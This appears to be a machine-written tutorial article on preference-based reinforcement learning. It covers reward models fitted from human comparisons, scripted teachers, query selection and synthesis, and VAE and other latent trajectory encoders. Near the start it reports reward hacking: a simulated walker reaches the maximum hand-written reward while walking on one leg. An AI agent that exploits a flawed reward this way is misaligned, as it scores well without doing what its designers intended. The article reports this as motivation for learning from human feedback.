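# Generating Preference Queries from Learned Trajectory Representations

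## Preference queries and what they cost

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot or simulated agent from people's comparisons of its behaviour. A person watches two short clips and picks the better one. A program fits a numerical reward to many such choices, and a standard learning algorithm then trains the agent to collect as much of that reward as it can. Researchers use the method when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily demonstrate it or write it down as a formula. The main resource it requires is human time, and since 2017 researchers have put much work into learning more from each answer. Some of this work encodes clips as points in a learned space and uses that space to choose or create pairs of clips.

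In reinforcement learning, a program observes the *state* of its environment at each time step, takes an *action*, and receives a number, the *reward*. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an example used in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021), the state is the image on the screen (or a short stack of recent images), the action is one of a fixed set of controls, and the reward is the game score. For a walking robot, the state might be the joint angles and speeds, and the action the torque at each joint. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and a *trajectory segment* is a stretch of consecutive steps short enough to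 show as a clip.

Somebody has to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A video game's score can serve as one, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points to tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to compute a suitable reward from the robot's sensors. A rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but fails to do what was intended. In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a simulated two-legged walker trained on its benchmark's hand-written reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. A walker trained with 200 human comparisons in place of that reward used both legs.

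### The loop

Christiano and colleagues gave the method a form that later work largely keeps. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. A program takes pairs of segments from those trajectories and sends them to a person. Each pair, together with the question which is better, is a *preference query*.
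3. Supervised learning refits the *reward model*, a neural network that scores each state and action, to the answers so far.

The clips in the experiments last one to two seconds. The person can choose either clip, declare a tie, or click "can't tell", which discards the pair. The instructions for the paid contractors asked for the clip "in which better things happen" and defined "better" for each task. For the simulated robot Hopper, movement to the right came first, and the height of the robot's centre broke ties. So on these benchmark tasks the contractors were mostly applying a written rule, which is easier to do consistently than judging by personal taste.

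Preference queries have to continue for as long as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, because the policy later reached situations the early clips had not covered. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, and its rallies repeated the same sequence endlessly.

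### From answers to a reward

A label covers a whole clip. Nobody tells the program which step in it was good, so the reward model has to find scores for single steps whose totals agree with the answers. Write $\sigma$ for a segment of $H$ steps and $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the reward model's score at step $t$. The segment's total is

$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat r(s_t, a_t).$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons, turns two totals into the probability that a person prefers one segment:

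$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left[\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2)\right]\right)}.$$

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in totals. If the totals are 3.0 and 1.0, the difference is 2.0, $\exp(-2.0)$ is about 0.135, and the probability of preferring the first segment is $1/1.135 = 0.881$. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap in Elo points between two players giving an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

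The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two segments' total rewards. Totals of 103.0 and 101.0 also give a probability of 0.881, so comparing segments of equal length cannot determine whether every step's reward should be slightly higher or lower by the same amount. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the model's outputs to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation before training the policy on them.

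Fitting the reward model is then a classification problem. Let $y$ be 1 if the person preferred $\sigma^1$, 0 if the person preferred $\sigma^2$, and 0.5 for a tie. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over the set $\mathcal D$ of answered queries:

$$\mathcal L = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, y) \in \mathcal D} \Big[\, y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-y) \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \Big].$$

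In the example, an answer favouring the first segment adds $-\log 0.881 = 0.127$ to the loss, while one favouring the second adds $-\log 0.119 = 2.127$. In the second case, the update lowers the first segment's total and raises the second's. A tie moves the two totals closer together.

People also make mistakes, even when one clip is far better than the other. The plain formula gives such a mistake almost zero probability when the gap in reward is wide, so a single wrong click could distort the whole reward model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random. With that correction, the example's prediction of 0.881 becomes $0.9 \times 0.881 + 0.05 = 0.843$, and no prediction can exceed 0.95, however wide the gap.

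Christiano and colleagues also trained an *ensemble* of reward models, in this case three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the answered queries. The reward is the average of the networks' rescaled outputs. To choose queries, they drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they showed people, and kept the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. If the three networks put the chance that the left clip wins at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the answers so far have not settled how to score clips like these, whereas 0.88, 0.87 and 0.90 suggest that they have. Disagreement serves here as an *acquisition function*, a score for how useful an answer should be.

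### The price of an answer

The costs reported in 2017 are out of date, but they indicate the scale of the problem. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons for each Atari game and 700 for each simulated robot. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average query, and the experiments with people required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in an Atari run.

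Those hours of labelling produced uneven results. On the robot tasks, training with 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward. The Atari games went less well, and on Qbert the agent never got past the first level with human answers, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The method looked better for behaviours with no reward function. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 queries, in under an hour. Five hours for one video game is manageable for a laboratory, but it is a lot to ask of someone who wants a household robot to change one habit.

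Longer clips do not eliminate the work of rating. In the same experiments, they were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. Raters needed a while just to understand the situation in a very short clip, but for longer clips, rating time grew roughly linearly with clip length. The team chose the shortest clips for which rating time followed this linear pattern.

In 2021, Lee and colleagues reduced the number of queries needed with PEBBLE. Their agent first explores without a task and earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so even the earliest clips show varied behaviour. It then learns from all its stored experience, and the program recomputes the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes. On three locomotion tasks, it matched an agent trained on the true reward using 1,400 queries. With 50 to 200 answers from the researchers themselves, it learned new behaviours such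 as waving a leg.

The exploration phase addresses the poor quality of an untrained agent's clips. Such an agent flails, and a person comparing two of its clips may have no idea which is better. This matters for generated queries because their value depends on the clips available.

### Programs that stand in for people

A *scripted teacher*, not a person, answered those 1,400 queries. This is a program that has access to the task's true reward function and uses it to answer each query. In its simplest form, the program adds up the true reward over each segment and picks the segment with the larger total. The agent receives only the answers, never the true reward.

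Most experiments in the field use scripted answers, mainly because human answers would take too long to collect. Learning curves vary from run to run, so PEBBLE averages each curve over ten runs. At four seconds an answer, ten runs of 1,400 queries would take a person more than fifteen hours, for one curve on one task. In the 2017 experiments, the curves for scripted answers average three or five runs, while each human curve is a single run. A known reward function also lets researchers measure how well the trained agent does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds practical difficulties of working with people, including interface design, delayed answers and answers of varying reliability.

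Methods look better when they are tested with a perfect teacher, though. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark that uses scripted teachers with human faults. One flips its answer 10% of the time. Another draws its answers at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it often errs on close pairs. A short-sighted one gives more weight to the end of the clip, and others skip pairs when neither clip is good or declare a tie when the totals are close. PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method performed fairly well with skips and ties, but often did badly when some labels were wrong.

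*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compares scripted preference labels with labels from a crowd of people on simulated standing, walking and running tasks. The scripted labels were a good proxy under some circumstances. Even where human and scripted labels disagreed, the resulting policies could end up about equally good, with human feedback ahead early in training and scripted feedback ahead late. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that scripted labels are a fair tool for developing methods. That seems right for simple locomotion, but it remains open whether it holds for tasks where people would judge by something other than speed and posture.

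*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) calls access to a perfect source of labels "a limiting assumption", yet its experiments still start from a scripted teacher, with 1,000 preference queries for the Walker and HalfCheetah robots and 4,000 for the harder Quadruped. Li and colleagues then corrupt the labels in ways that depend on the clips, for instance with more errors on pairs that look alike. In some of these settings a leading method for filtering out wrong labels did much worse, and in most of them a method without any filter outperformed it.

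Scripted teachers have a further weakness when clips are generated. A program can add up the reward of any sequence of states and actions that the reward function accepts, even if the sequence is strange or physically impossible, but a person watching it may click "can't tell". People also cannot see everything that a reward function measures. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques from their robot tasks because torques do not show on video. An *answerable query* is a pair of clips that a person can understand and compare consistently, and a perfect scripted teacher treats every query as answerable.

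### Selecting a pair, making a pair, making up the answer

For example, a delivery robot might share a corridor with pedestrians and have a store of clips from its past runs. In clip A the robot passes a pedestrian slowly at a distance of 1.5 metres, and in clip B it passes quickly at 0.5 metres.

*Query selection* means choosing a pair of segments that the robot has already performed. The program searches the stored segments for a pair, and a person judges which of the two is better.

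*Query synthesis* means creating at least one new segment for a pair that a person will judge. Suppose no stored clip shows the robot passing quickly at 1.5 metres, so the stored clips can't reveal whether a person prefers distance or slowness. The program computes such a trajectory and shows it beside A. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied query synthesis to simulated driving. The method converged on the desired reward faster than alternatives that did not synthesise queries or did not choose them actively, and the paper also tested it with real people.

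A *synthetic labelled pair* is a created pair that nobody judges. Suppose a person has already preferred A to B. The program makes a variant of each, with passing distances of 1.4 and 0.6 metres, and adds the new pair to the training data, labelled on the assumption that the preference carries over. *SEQUEL* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2024) creates such pairs with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a segment into a short vector and can turn vectors back into segments. The label on a created pair is an inference, and so is a *pseudo-label*, which a model gives to an unjudged pair and which then counts in training as a person's answer. *SURF* (2022) brought pseudo-labelling, a form of semi-supervised learning, to preference-based training.

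The literature uses "synthesis" for both kinds of creation. Sadigh and colleagues synthesise queries and ask people to answer them, while Marta and colleagues use "Query Synthesis" in their subtitle for pairs that need no further human answer. Kaufmann and colleagues also apply "synthesise" to pairing up stored trajectories, which is selection. A reader can tell the two kinds of creation apart by checking whether a person sees the new pair.

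The meaning of a reported number of queries depends on whether people label the generated pairs. With 100 human answers, a method that synthesises pairs for people to judge trains on 100 human labels. A method that creates labelled pairs trains on those 100 plus however many more its designers choose to generate. A person shown a baffling clip loses a few seconds and answers "can't tell", but a wrong label on a pair that nobody watches is used to train the reward model as if a person had given it.

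## Turning a trajectory segment into a point in a latent space

A recorded segment is a long list of numbers, and editing the list directly rarely produces a usable new segment. Suppose two clips show the same robot walking, half a stride out of step. Averaging their joint angles at each timestep gives a robot whose legs barely move, because a forward swing in one clip cancels a backward swing in the other. Methods that create segments therefore usually represent each one as a point in a learned latent space with fewer dimensions, ideally one where the point halfway between two walks is also a walk.

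An *encoder* is a neural network that maps a segment to a short list of numbers, its *latent vector*. The *latent space* is the space of all such vectors, so each segment becomes a point in it, and the distance between two segments is the distance between their points. A *decoder* is a second network that maps a latent vector back to a sequence of states and actions. The training data and objective determine which segments end up close together.

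### What goes into the encoder

Li and colleagues trained VAEs for three simulated robots, on trajectories from an earlier run of preference-based training, and used distances in the resulting spaces to decide which labels to corrupt in their noise experiments. The VAEs had these sizes:

| Robot | State numbers per step | Action numbers per step | Steps | Input size | Latent size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
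| Cheetah | 17 | 6 | 50 | 1,150 | 128 |
| Walker | 24 | 6 | 50 | 1,500 | 256 |
| Quadruped | 78 | 12 | 50 | 4,500 | 512 |

The input is every state and action in the segment, laid end to end. In the DeepMind Control Suite, the benchmark that supplies these robots, Cheetah's state has 17 numbers (such as joint angles and speeds) and its action has six (one torque per joint), or 23 numbers per step. Cheetah's input has 1,150 numbers, which is 50 steps. The same calculation also gives exactly 50 for Walker and Quadruped, so the segments were almost certainly 50 steps long.

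The latent vector is about a ninth as long as the input for Cheetah and Quadruped, and about a sixth as long for Walker. Segments can be compressed this much because the numbers in them are far from independent. Given Cheetah's first state and its 50 actions, a simulator can recompute all the later states, so 17 + 300 = 317 numbers determine the whole segment. Reducing those 317 numbers to 128 requires exploiting regularities in the behaviour, such as the repetition in a gait, and losing some detail.

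For Cheetah, the encoder is a plain network whose layers narrow from 1,024 units to 512, 256 and 128. For the other two robots, Li and colleagues used a transformer, a network in which the calculation for each time step can use information from all the other steps.

### The VAE objective

An encoder and decoder that learn only to reproduce their input can leave the latent space full of gaps. The encoder maps each training segment to a single point, and the decoder trains only at those points, so its output between them may be nonsense. The variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced, reduces the gaps by encoding each segment as a small cloud of points and pulling all the clouds towards the same region.

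Write $x$ for the list of numbers in a segment and $z$ for a latent vector. The model treats every segment as the result of two steps. First, $z$ comes from a standard normal distribution $p(z)$, in which each coordinate is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Then the decoder gives a probability density $p(x \mid z)$ for the segment. A good model assigns high probability to the segments in the training data:

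$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz.$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network and 128 latent coordinates, and nearly all values of $z$ contribute almost nothing to it. The encoder narrows the search. For each $x$ it supplies a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over the latent vectors that could plausibly have produced that segment. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the integral turns it into an average over $q$. Because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms,

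$$\log p(x) = \log \mathbb E_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(x \mid z)\,p(z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are identical. Training raises the right-hand side, or equivalently lowers its negative:

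$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{VAE}} = \underbrace{\mathbb E_{q}\big[-\log p(x \mid z)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{divergence from a standard normal}}.$$

Both terms have simple forms in practice. If the decoder's output $\hat x$ is the centre of a normal distribution with variance 1, the reconstruction error is $\tfrac12\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$ plus a constant, so it is half the sum of the squared errors over all the numbers in the segment. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $v_j$ for each latent coordinate, and the divergence is

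$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac12 \sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + v_j - 1 - \ln v_j\right).$$

A coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 adds nothing to the divergence. Moving its mean to 2 adds 2.0, and shrinking its variance to 0.01 adds 1.8. Minimising reconstruction error alone would lead to narrow distributions that are far apart, since the decoder could then distinguish every segment. The divergence penalises both small variances and means far from 0.

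This balance makes interpolation possible. At each training step, the program draws a random point from a segment's cloud, and the decoder must reconstruct the segment from it. Neighbouring points therefore decode to nearly the same segment, and where clouds overlap, the decoded output changes gradually from one segment to another. Sampling also depends on the divergence term, which keeps the combined clouds roughly in the shape of a standard normal distribution. A program can therefore draw 128 random numbers from that distribution and decode them into a new segment without starting from a recorded clip.

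Neither is guaranteed to work well. Random draws from a standard normal in 128 dimensions nearly all lie about $\sqrt{128} = 11.3$ from the origin, and very few lie closer than 9. The midpoint between two independent draws is only about 8 from the origin, in a region rarely covered in the decoder's training. Weighting the divergence too heavily also makes every cloud the same standard normal, so that the latent vector carries no information about the segment, while weighting it too lightly brings back the gaps. Li and colleagues gave both terms a weight of 1.

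### Training on judgements of similarity

A VAE needs no human answers, but nothing in its objective refers to what people care about. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, trained an encoder on people's judgements of likeness instead. A person watches three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. Write $d$ for the squared distance between two latent vectors. If $A$ and $P$ are the matching pair and $N$ is the odd one out, the loss is

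$$\ell(A, P, N) = \max\big(d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\; 0\big).$$

The loss is zero when $N$ is farther from $A$ than $P$ is by at least the margin $\alpha$. With a margin of 1, distances from $A$ of 1.0 to $P$ and 1.5 to $N$ give a loss of 0.5, and the update moves $P$ closer to $A$ and $N$ farther away. The program applies the formula twice to each answer, once with each member of the matching pair as $A$.

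The main test used a simulated robot arm that moves over a table near a laptop and a person. Each trajectory has 21 steps of 97 numbers, or 2,037 numbers, which the encoder reduces to a latent vector of six. A script standing in for a human judged similarity by four features: height above the table, whether the arm held its load upright, distance from the laptop and distance from the person. Bobu and colleagues then checked whether a linear formula could recover the four features from the latent vector, and how well a reward model on top of the encoder predicted preferences under 20 randomly chosen reward functions.

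With 1,000 similarity answers, the encoder did better on both checks than a VAE, encoders that learned from preference queries, and an untrained network with random weights. With 100 answers, it predicted preferences on the arm no better than chance. The VAE was comparable to most of the alternatives in a small grid world with 19 input numbers, but did much worse on the arm. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it is hard to learn a useful representation through reconstruction when the input is large and its numbers are strongly correlated, as a robot's joint positions over time are.

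Ten people then answered 100 similarity queries each, in a version of the task with only the table and the laptop as features. The encoder trained on all 1,000 answers was about twice as good at predicting the two features as a random network. Training on similarity answers also improved predictions of the participants' preferences, including those of a participant whose answers Bobu and colleagues had left out of training. The gain was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants had trouble trading off the two features, and some judged similarity differently depending on the viewing angle. Most had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters had told all of them which two features mattered, so the study provides little evidence about whether the method can discover features that nobody has named.

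Similarity answers also take human time. A thousand of them is more than the 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used to train each simulated robot in 2017. The extra work is worthwhile only if many people or tasks share the encoder, as Bobu and colleagues intend.

The six numbers encode whatever people use to judge two movements similar. They omit most other information, including the arm's exact path, and the method has no decoder to reconstruct it.

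### Training on preference labels

Preference answers can shape the latent space directly. SARA, the method described in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025), puts every preferred trajectory into one set and every rejected one into another, and discards the record of which was compared with which. One transformer encodes each trajectory separately. SARA then randomly splits each set in half, and a second transformer turns each half into a single vector of 16 numbers.

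Training pulls the vectors for the two preferred halves together, does the same for the two rejected halves, and pushes preferred and rejected apart. The program reshuffles the halves in every pass through the data, so the encoder cannot rely on particular groupings. Afterwards, the whole preferred set goes through the network to give one fixed vector $z^*_p$. The reward at time $t$ is the cosine similarity between that vector and the encoding $z_t$ of the trajectory so far:

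$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z^*_p).$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. This replaces the Bradley–Terry reward model.

SARA is meant to limit the damage from wrong labels. A single mislabelled pair pushes a Bradley–Terry model in the wrong direction, whereas a mislabelled trajectory in SARA is one member of a large set and may look unlike the rest. Rajaram and colleagues flipped some of the human labels in existing datasets and trained policies on the resulting rewards. On one dataset for the Hopper robot, flipping 20% of the labels lowered SARA's score from 84.7 to 82.9, while a transformer trained with the Bradley–Terry loss fell from 74.5 to 49.8. Single results like these are noisy, since the Bradley–Terry model scored higher with 10% of the labels flipped (86.3) than with none. SARA beat the Bradley–Terry model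 in 16 of 24 combinations of task and error rate. With unflipped labels and many expert trajectories, SARA could do clearly worse than its rivals. On another Hopper dataset, it scored 80.5, while a method that learns a policy without a reward model scored 108.1.

SARA's encoder needs to keep only the information that separates preferred from rejected behaviour on one task. In a small demonstration with a two-joint arm, every preferred trajectory moved counterclockwise. Nobody gave the encoder that rule, but adding its reward to the task reward led the arm to take the counterclockwise route to a new target even when the clockwise route was shorter. Getting clockwise movement would require new labels and a new encoder. The encoder reduces as many as 6,900 numbers (100 steps of 69 numbers each, for a robot in a simulated kitchen) to 16, and SARA has no decoder to turn those 16 back into a trajectory.

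### Training on language

A preference answer does not explain why one clip is better. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, let people say what they would change about a single clip, for example that the robot should move farther from the stove. To make such sentences usable, they trained a trajectory encoder and a language encoder to share one latent space. Each training example consists of trajectories $A$ and $B$ and a sentence $l$ that describes how $B$ differs from $A$. With $\phi$ for a trajectory's vector and $\psi_l$ for the sentence's, the loss is

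$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{align}} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\psi_l^\top(\phi_B - \phi_A)\right)}.$$

The loss is small when the step from $A$ to $B$ points in the same direction as the sentence's embedding, so "move faster" comes to correspond to a direction in the space. In this phase, the sentence describes only how $B$ differs from $A$, not which is preferred. On new examples, the directions agreed 84.9% of the time in one simulated environment and 82.9% in the other, where guessing would give 50%.

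When a person comments on a clip with vector $\phi$, the program adds the comment's vector $\psi_l$ and treats $\phi + \psi_l$ as an improved trajectory. Hirota and colleagues call this trajectory "imaginary" because it exists only as a point in the latent space. The reward model takes latent vectors as input, so it can learn to score $\phi + \psi_l$ above $\phi$ even though nobody knows what the new trajectory would look like. The two vectors form a synthetic labelled pair, with a label based on the person's comment about the original clip.

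Ten people used the method with a real robot arm meant to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. Each gave 20 answers in language and answered 20 ordinary comparisons. Average survey scores were 23.9% higher for language. Language also took 11.3% less time per query, even with typing, because people watched one clip instead of two. Nine of the ten were satisfied with the time language took, but only one was satisfied with the time comparisons took. However, eight people found comparisons convenient, while six found language convenient. Both methods used randomly chosen clips, so the study does not show how language would fare against well-chosen comparisons.

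The latent space preserves the aspects of movement that its training sentences describe. For the real robot, these were speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. Other differences affect the training loss only if they correlate with one of these three.

### Getting a clip back out

The VAE is the only one of these four kinds of encoder that comes with a decoder, so only its latent space can be used to generate a new segment to show a person. For Cheetah, the decoder turns 128 numbers into 1,150. The program cuts these into 50 steps, and then places the simulated robot in each decoded state and draws a frame. Cheetah's 17 state numbers leave out its horizontal position, so the program recovers it by adding up the decoded speeds. The procedure doesn't ensure that a real robot could get from one frame to the next.

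A researcher could train a decoder for the other encoders afterwards, but it could not recover information they had discarded. If six numbers record little more than the arm's height, how level it held its load, and its distance from the laptop and the person, many different arm movements will share the same six numbers. A decoder trained to minimise squared error would output the average of those movements, which may not resemble any of them.

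The alternative is to look for an existing trajectory near the desired point. To show someone an improvement, Hirota and colleagues search a fixed set for the trajectory whose difference from the current one best matches the sentence. In their real-robot study, the set held 32 trajectories. Some participants needed many rounds to reach a trajectory they were happy with, and one explanation the paper offers is that the set may not have contained the behaviour they wanted. Hirota and colleagues note that reinforcement learning or a planning algorithm could construct a matching trajectory, but this would take more computation.

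Some methods encode something other than a whole segment, such as the difference between the two segments of a pair, or each timestep in a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. These methods too can show a person a new clip only if they can decode the latent vector into states or images.

### Whether nearby points look alike to a person

Methods that generate pairs usually assume that segments close together in the latent space would seem similar to a person, and the labels inferred for new pairs depend on this assumption. There is good reason to doubt it for a VAE.

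Three 50-step clips might show a robot arm reaching past a glass. In the first, the gripper just misses the glass. In the second, it is 1 cm farther forward for five steps and touches the glass. In the third, it is 5 cm higher than in the first for the whole clip and misses the glass. If we compare only the gripper's position, scaled so that 10 cm counts as 1, the squared distance between the first and second clips is $5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.05$. Between the first and third it is $50 \times 0.5^2 = 12.5$, 250 times as much. But a person who cares about the glass would say that the first and third clips are alike and that the second is the bad one.

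The VAE's objective gives the encoder almost no incentive to record the touch. If the latent vector does not distinguish the touch from the miss, the decoder minimizes its error by placing the gripper halfway between the two positions, 0.5 cm from each. That adds $\tfrac12 \times 5 \times 0.05^2 \approx 0.006$ to the reconstruction error. If touches and misses are equally common, reliably recording which one happened adds at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the divergence. With equal weights on the two terms, the total loss is therefore lower when the latent vector omits the touch. Weighting the divergence by 0.01, as Bobu and colleagues did in their VAE, reduces this increase to about 0.007, roughly equal to the reconstruction error that recording the touch would remove.

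This can lead to wrong labels on generated pairs. A decoded variant of the near miss may show the gripper touching the glass, and a program that copies the original label would then teach the reward model that touching glasses is good. The problem is smaller if the state includes the glass's position and the glass falls over within the clip, because many numbers in the state then change a lot. The problem remains for a light tap, a touch at the very end of the clip, and any object that the state does not record.

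People also miss small details. In a simulated football task that Li and colleagues give as an example, the ball is barely visible, so a person may overlook a difference that affects the outcome. Two segments can therefore look alike to a person without being equally good, and a label can be wrong because of either kind of similarity.

Bobu and colleagues used a grid world in which a robot carries a cup past a laptop. Some trajectories took very different routes but were alike in the features that mattered, because they all stayed far from the laptop and held the cup on its side. Others followed nearly the same route, up and then right, but differed in the angle of the cup and the distance from the laptop. An encoder trained on answers to similarity questions grouped the trajectories by these features rather than by route.

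Human answers would help with the glass only if they showed that touching it matters. For SIRL, someone would have to see three clips in which a touch makes one the odd one out, and such triplets would be rare if the program chose clips at random. SARA would need enough labelled trajectories in which touching the glass coincided with rejection. For the language method, the glass would have to appear in the training data, since Hirota and colleagues report that their model is limited to feedback about objects that appeared in its pretraining data.

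One compromise is to train a VAE first and then adjust its encoder with human answers. Bobu and colleagues tried this with similarity judgements. Starting from the VAE helped in the grid world, but on the robot arm it gave worse results than starting from scratch once there were enough judgements to learn from.

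## Choosing which existing segments to compare

Even a small set of clips contains more pairs than a person can practically judge. One baseline in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) collects up to 200 trajectories from the current policy in each round, forms every possible pair, and requests labels for only the few highest-scoring pairs. Two hundred trajectories make 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs, which would take a person about 22 hours to judge at four seconds each.

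Query selection methods score candidate pairs on up to three properties. A query is *uncertain* if the reward model cannot predict the answer. It is *diverse* if its two clips differ, or if it differs from the rest of its batch. It is *relevant* if the current policy still behaves the way the clips show. These properties often conflict, and several recent methods give relevance much more weight than earlier methods did.

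### A score for each property

The usual measure of uncertainty is disagreement within an ensemble, the rule that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. Let $P_i$ be the probability that reward network $i$ gives to the first segment winning, and let $\bar P$ be the average over all $N$ networks. The score is the variance of the predictions:

$$u(\sigma^1, \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(P_i - \bar P\right)^2.$$

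Another rule picks pairs whose average prediction is close to 0.5. Unlike disagreement, this rule can keep selecting pairs of equally good clips, because every well-trained network will predict 0.5 for them and further answers will not change that. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DUO* that the rule therefore tends to choose pairs that people find hard to judge. It does about as well as disagreement in tests with scripted teachers, but those tests don't measure how tiring close comparisons are for people.

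Diversity matters because programs usually send queries in batches. In common settings for PEBBLE, a batch has 10 queries for the Walker robot and 100 for Quadruped, and the program refits the reward model only after the whole batch. If the networks disagree about one kind of stumble, the 100 most uncertain pairs may all show that stumble, even though a few answers about it would have been enough.

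Distance in a latent space can measure diversity. A program can favour pairs of segments with a large distance $\lVert z^1 - z^2 \rVert$ between their latent vectors $z^1$ and $z^2$. To spread out a whole batch, it can represent each query as one vector, for instance by joining $z^1$ and $z^2$ end to end, and group these vectors with *k-means clustering*. This algorithm starts with $K$ centres, then repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its vectors, until the groups stop changing. The program then sends only the query nearest to each centre.

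For relevance, Feng and colleagues add up the log-probabilities that the current policy $\pi$ gives to the actions in a trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ steps:

$$O(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The score is high if the policy would probably take the same actions in the same states. It leaves out the environment's transition probabilities, which are unknown but do not depend on the policy. A simpler measure is age, since the newest trajectories come from the current policy or one much like it.

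### Six clips and three different choices

Suppose a robot learning to walk has six stored clips. The table gives each clip an invented position in a two-dimensional latent space, a total reward from each of three networks, and a log-probability under the current policy.

| Clip | Behaviour | Latent position | Total rewards | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Steady walk | (0, 1) | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | −5 |
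| B | Slightly quicker walk | (0.4, 1) | 2.5, 2.2, 2.8 | −15 |
| C | Hopping on one leg | (1, 2) | 3.0, 1.0, 0.0 | −40 |
| D | Shuffling on its knees | (−1, 1) | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | −40 |
| E | Lying still | (−3, −1) | −2.0, −2.0, −2.0 | −90 |
| F | Flailing on its back | (3, −1) | −3.0, −3.0, −3.0 | −110 |

There are 15 possible pairs. Disagreement selects C and D, because the networks predict probabilities of 0.92, 0.38 and 0.08 that hopping beats shuffling. These predictions have a variance of 0.12, compared with 0.003 for A and B. Latent distance selects E and F, which are 6 units apart. Relevance selects A and B, the two clips the current policy is most likely to produce.

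None of these is obviously the best query. The robot has largely stopped hopping and shuffling, so an answer about C and D may not affect what it does next. E and F look very different, but both are useless behaviours. A and B show what the robot does now, but a person may struggle to tell them apart, and all three networks already predict that the person will prefer B.

### VARIQuery: diversity in a VAE's latent space

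Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023), in *VARIQuery*, used a VAE to find varied queries, a year before the same group used one to create pairs in SEQUEL. The method has four steps:

1. Train a VAE on sequences of states from the agent's experience.
2. Encode each candidate segment as a latent vector.
3. Spread the choice of segments over the latent space. Holk (2025), in *Improving Sample-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, his doctoral thesis, describes this as picking from different clusters.
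4. Take the reward model's estimates into account when forming the queries, so that variety is not the only criterion.

The encoder receives states without actions. For Walker, this leaves out the six torques at each step, which a person watching the clip cannot see.

The six clips illustrate how the last two steps interact. With three clusters, k-means groups A, B, C and D together and leaves E and F in clusters of their own. If the program must take its two clips from different clusters, and then picks the available pair the reward networks disagree on most, it selects C and E. The networks already agree on the likely answer for this pair, with predictions of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.88 that hopping beats lying still. They disagree more on C and D than on any other pair, but the program can't select those clips because they are in the same cluster. With five clusters, C and D would be in separate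 clusters and the program would select them. The number of clusters therefore determines how much uncertainty the program gives up for variety.

At the start of training, clustering segments in a VAE's latent space has an advantage over choosing them by how much the reward networks disagree. Before the first human answer, the networks differ only because of their random starting weights, so their disagreement is unrelated to what people want. But the VAE can already separate walking from lying down.

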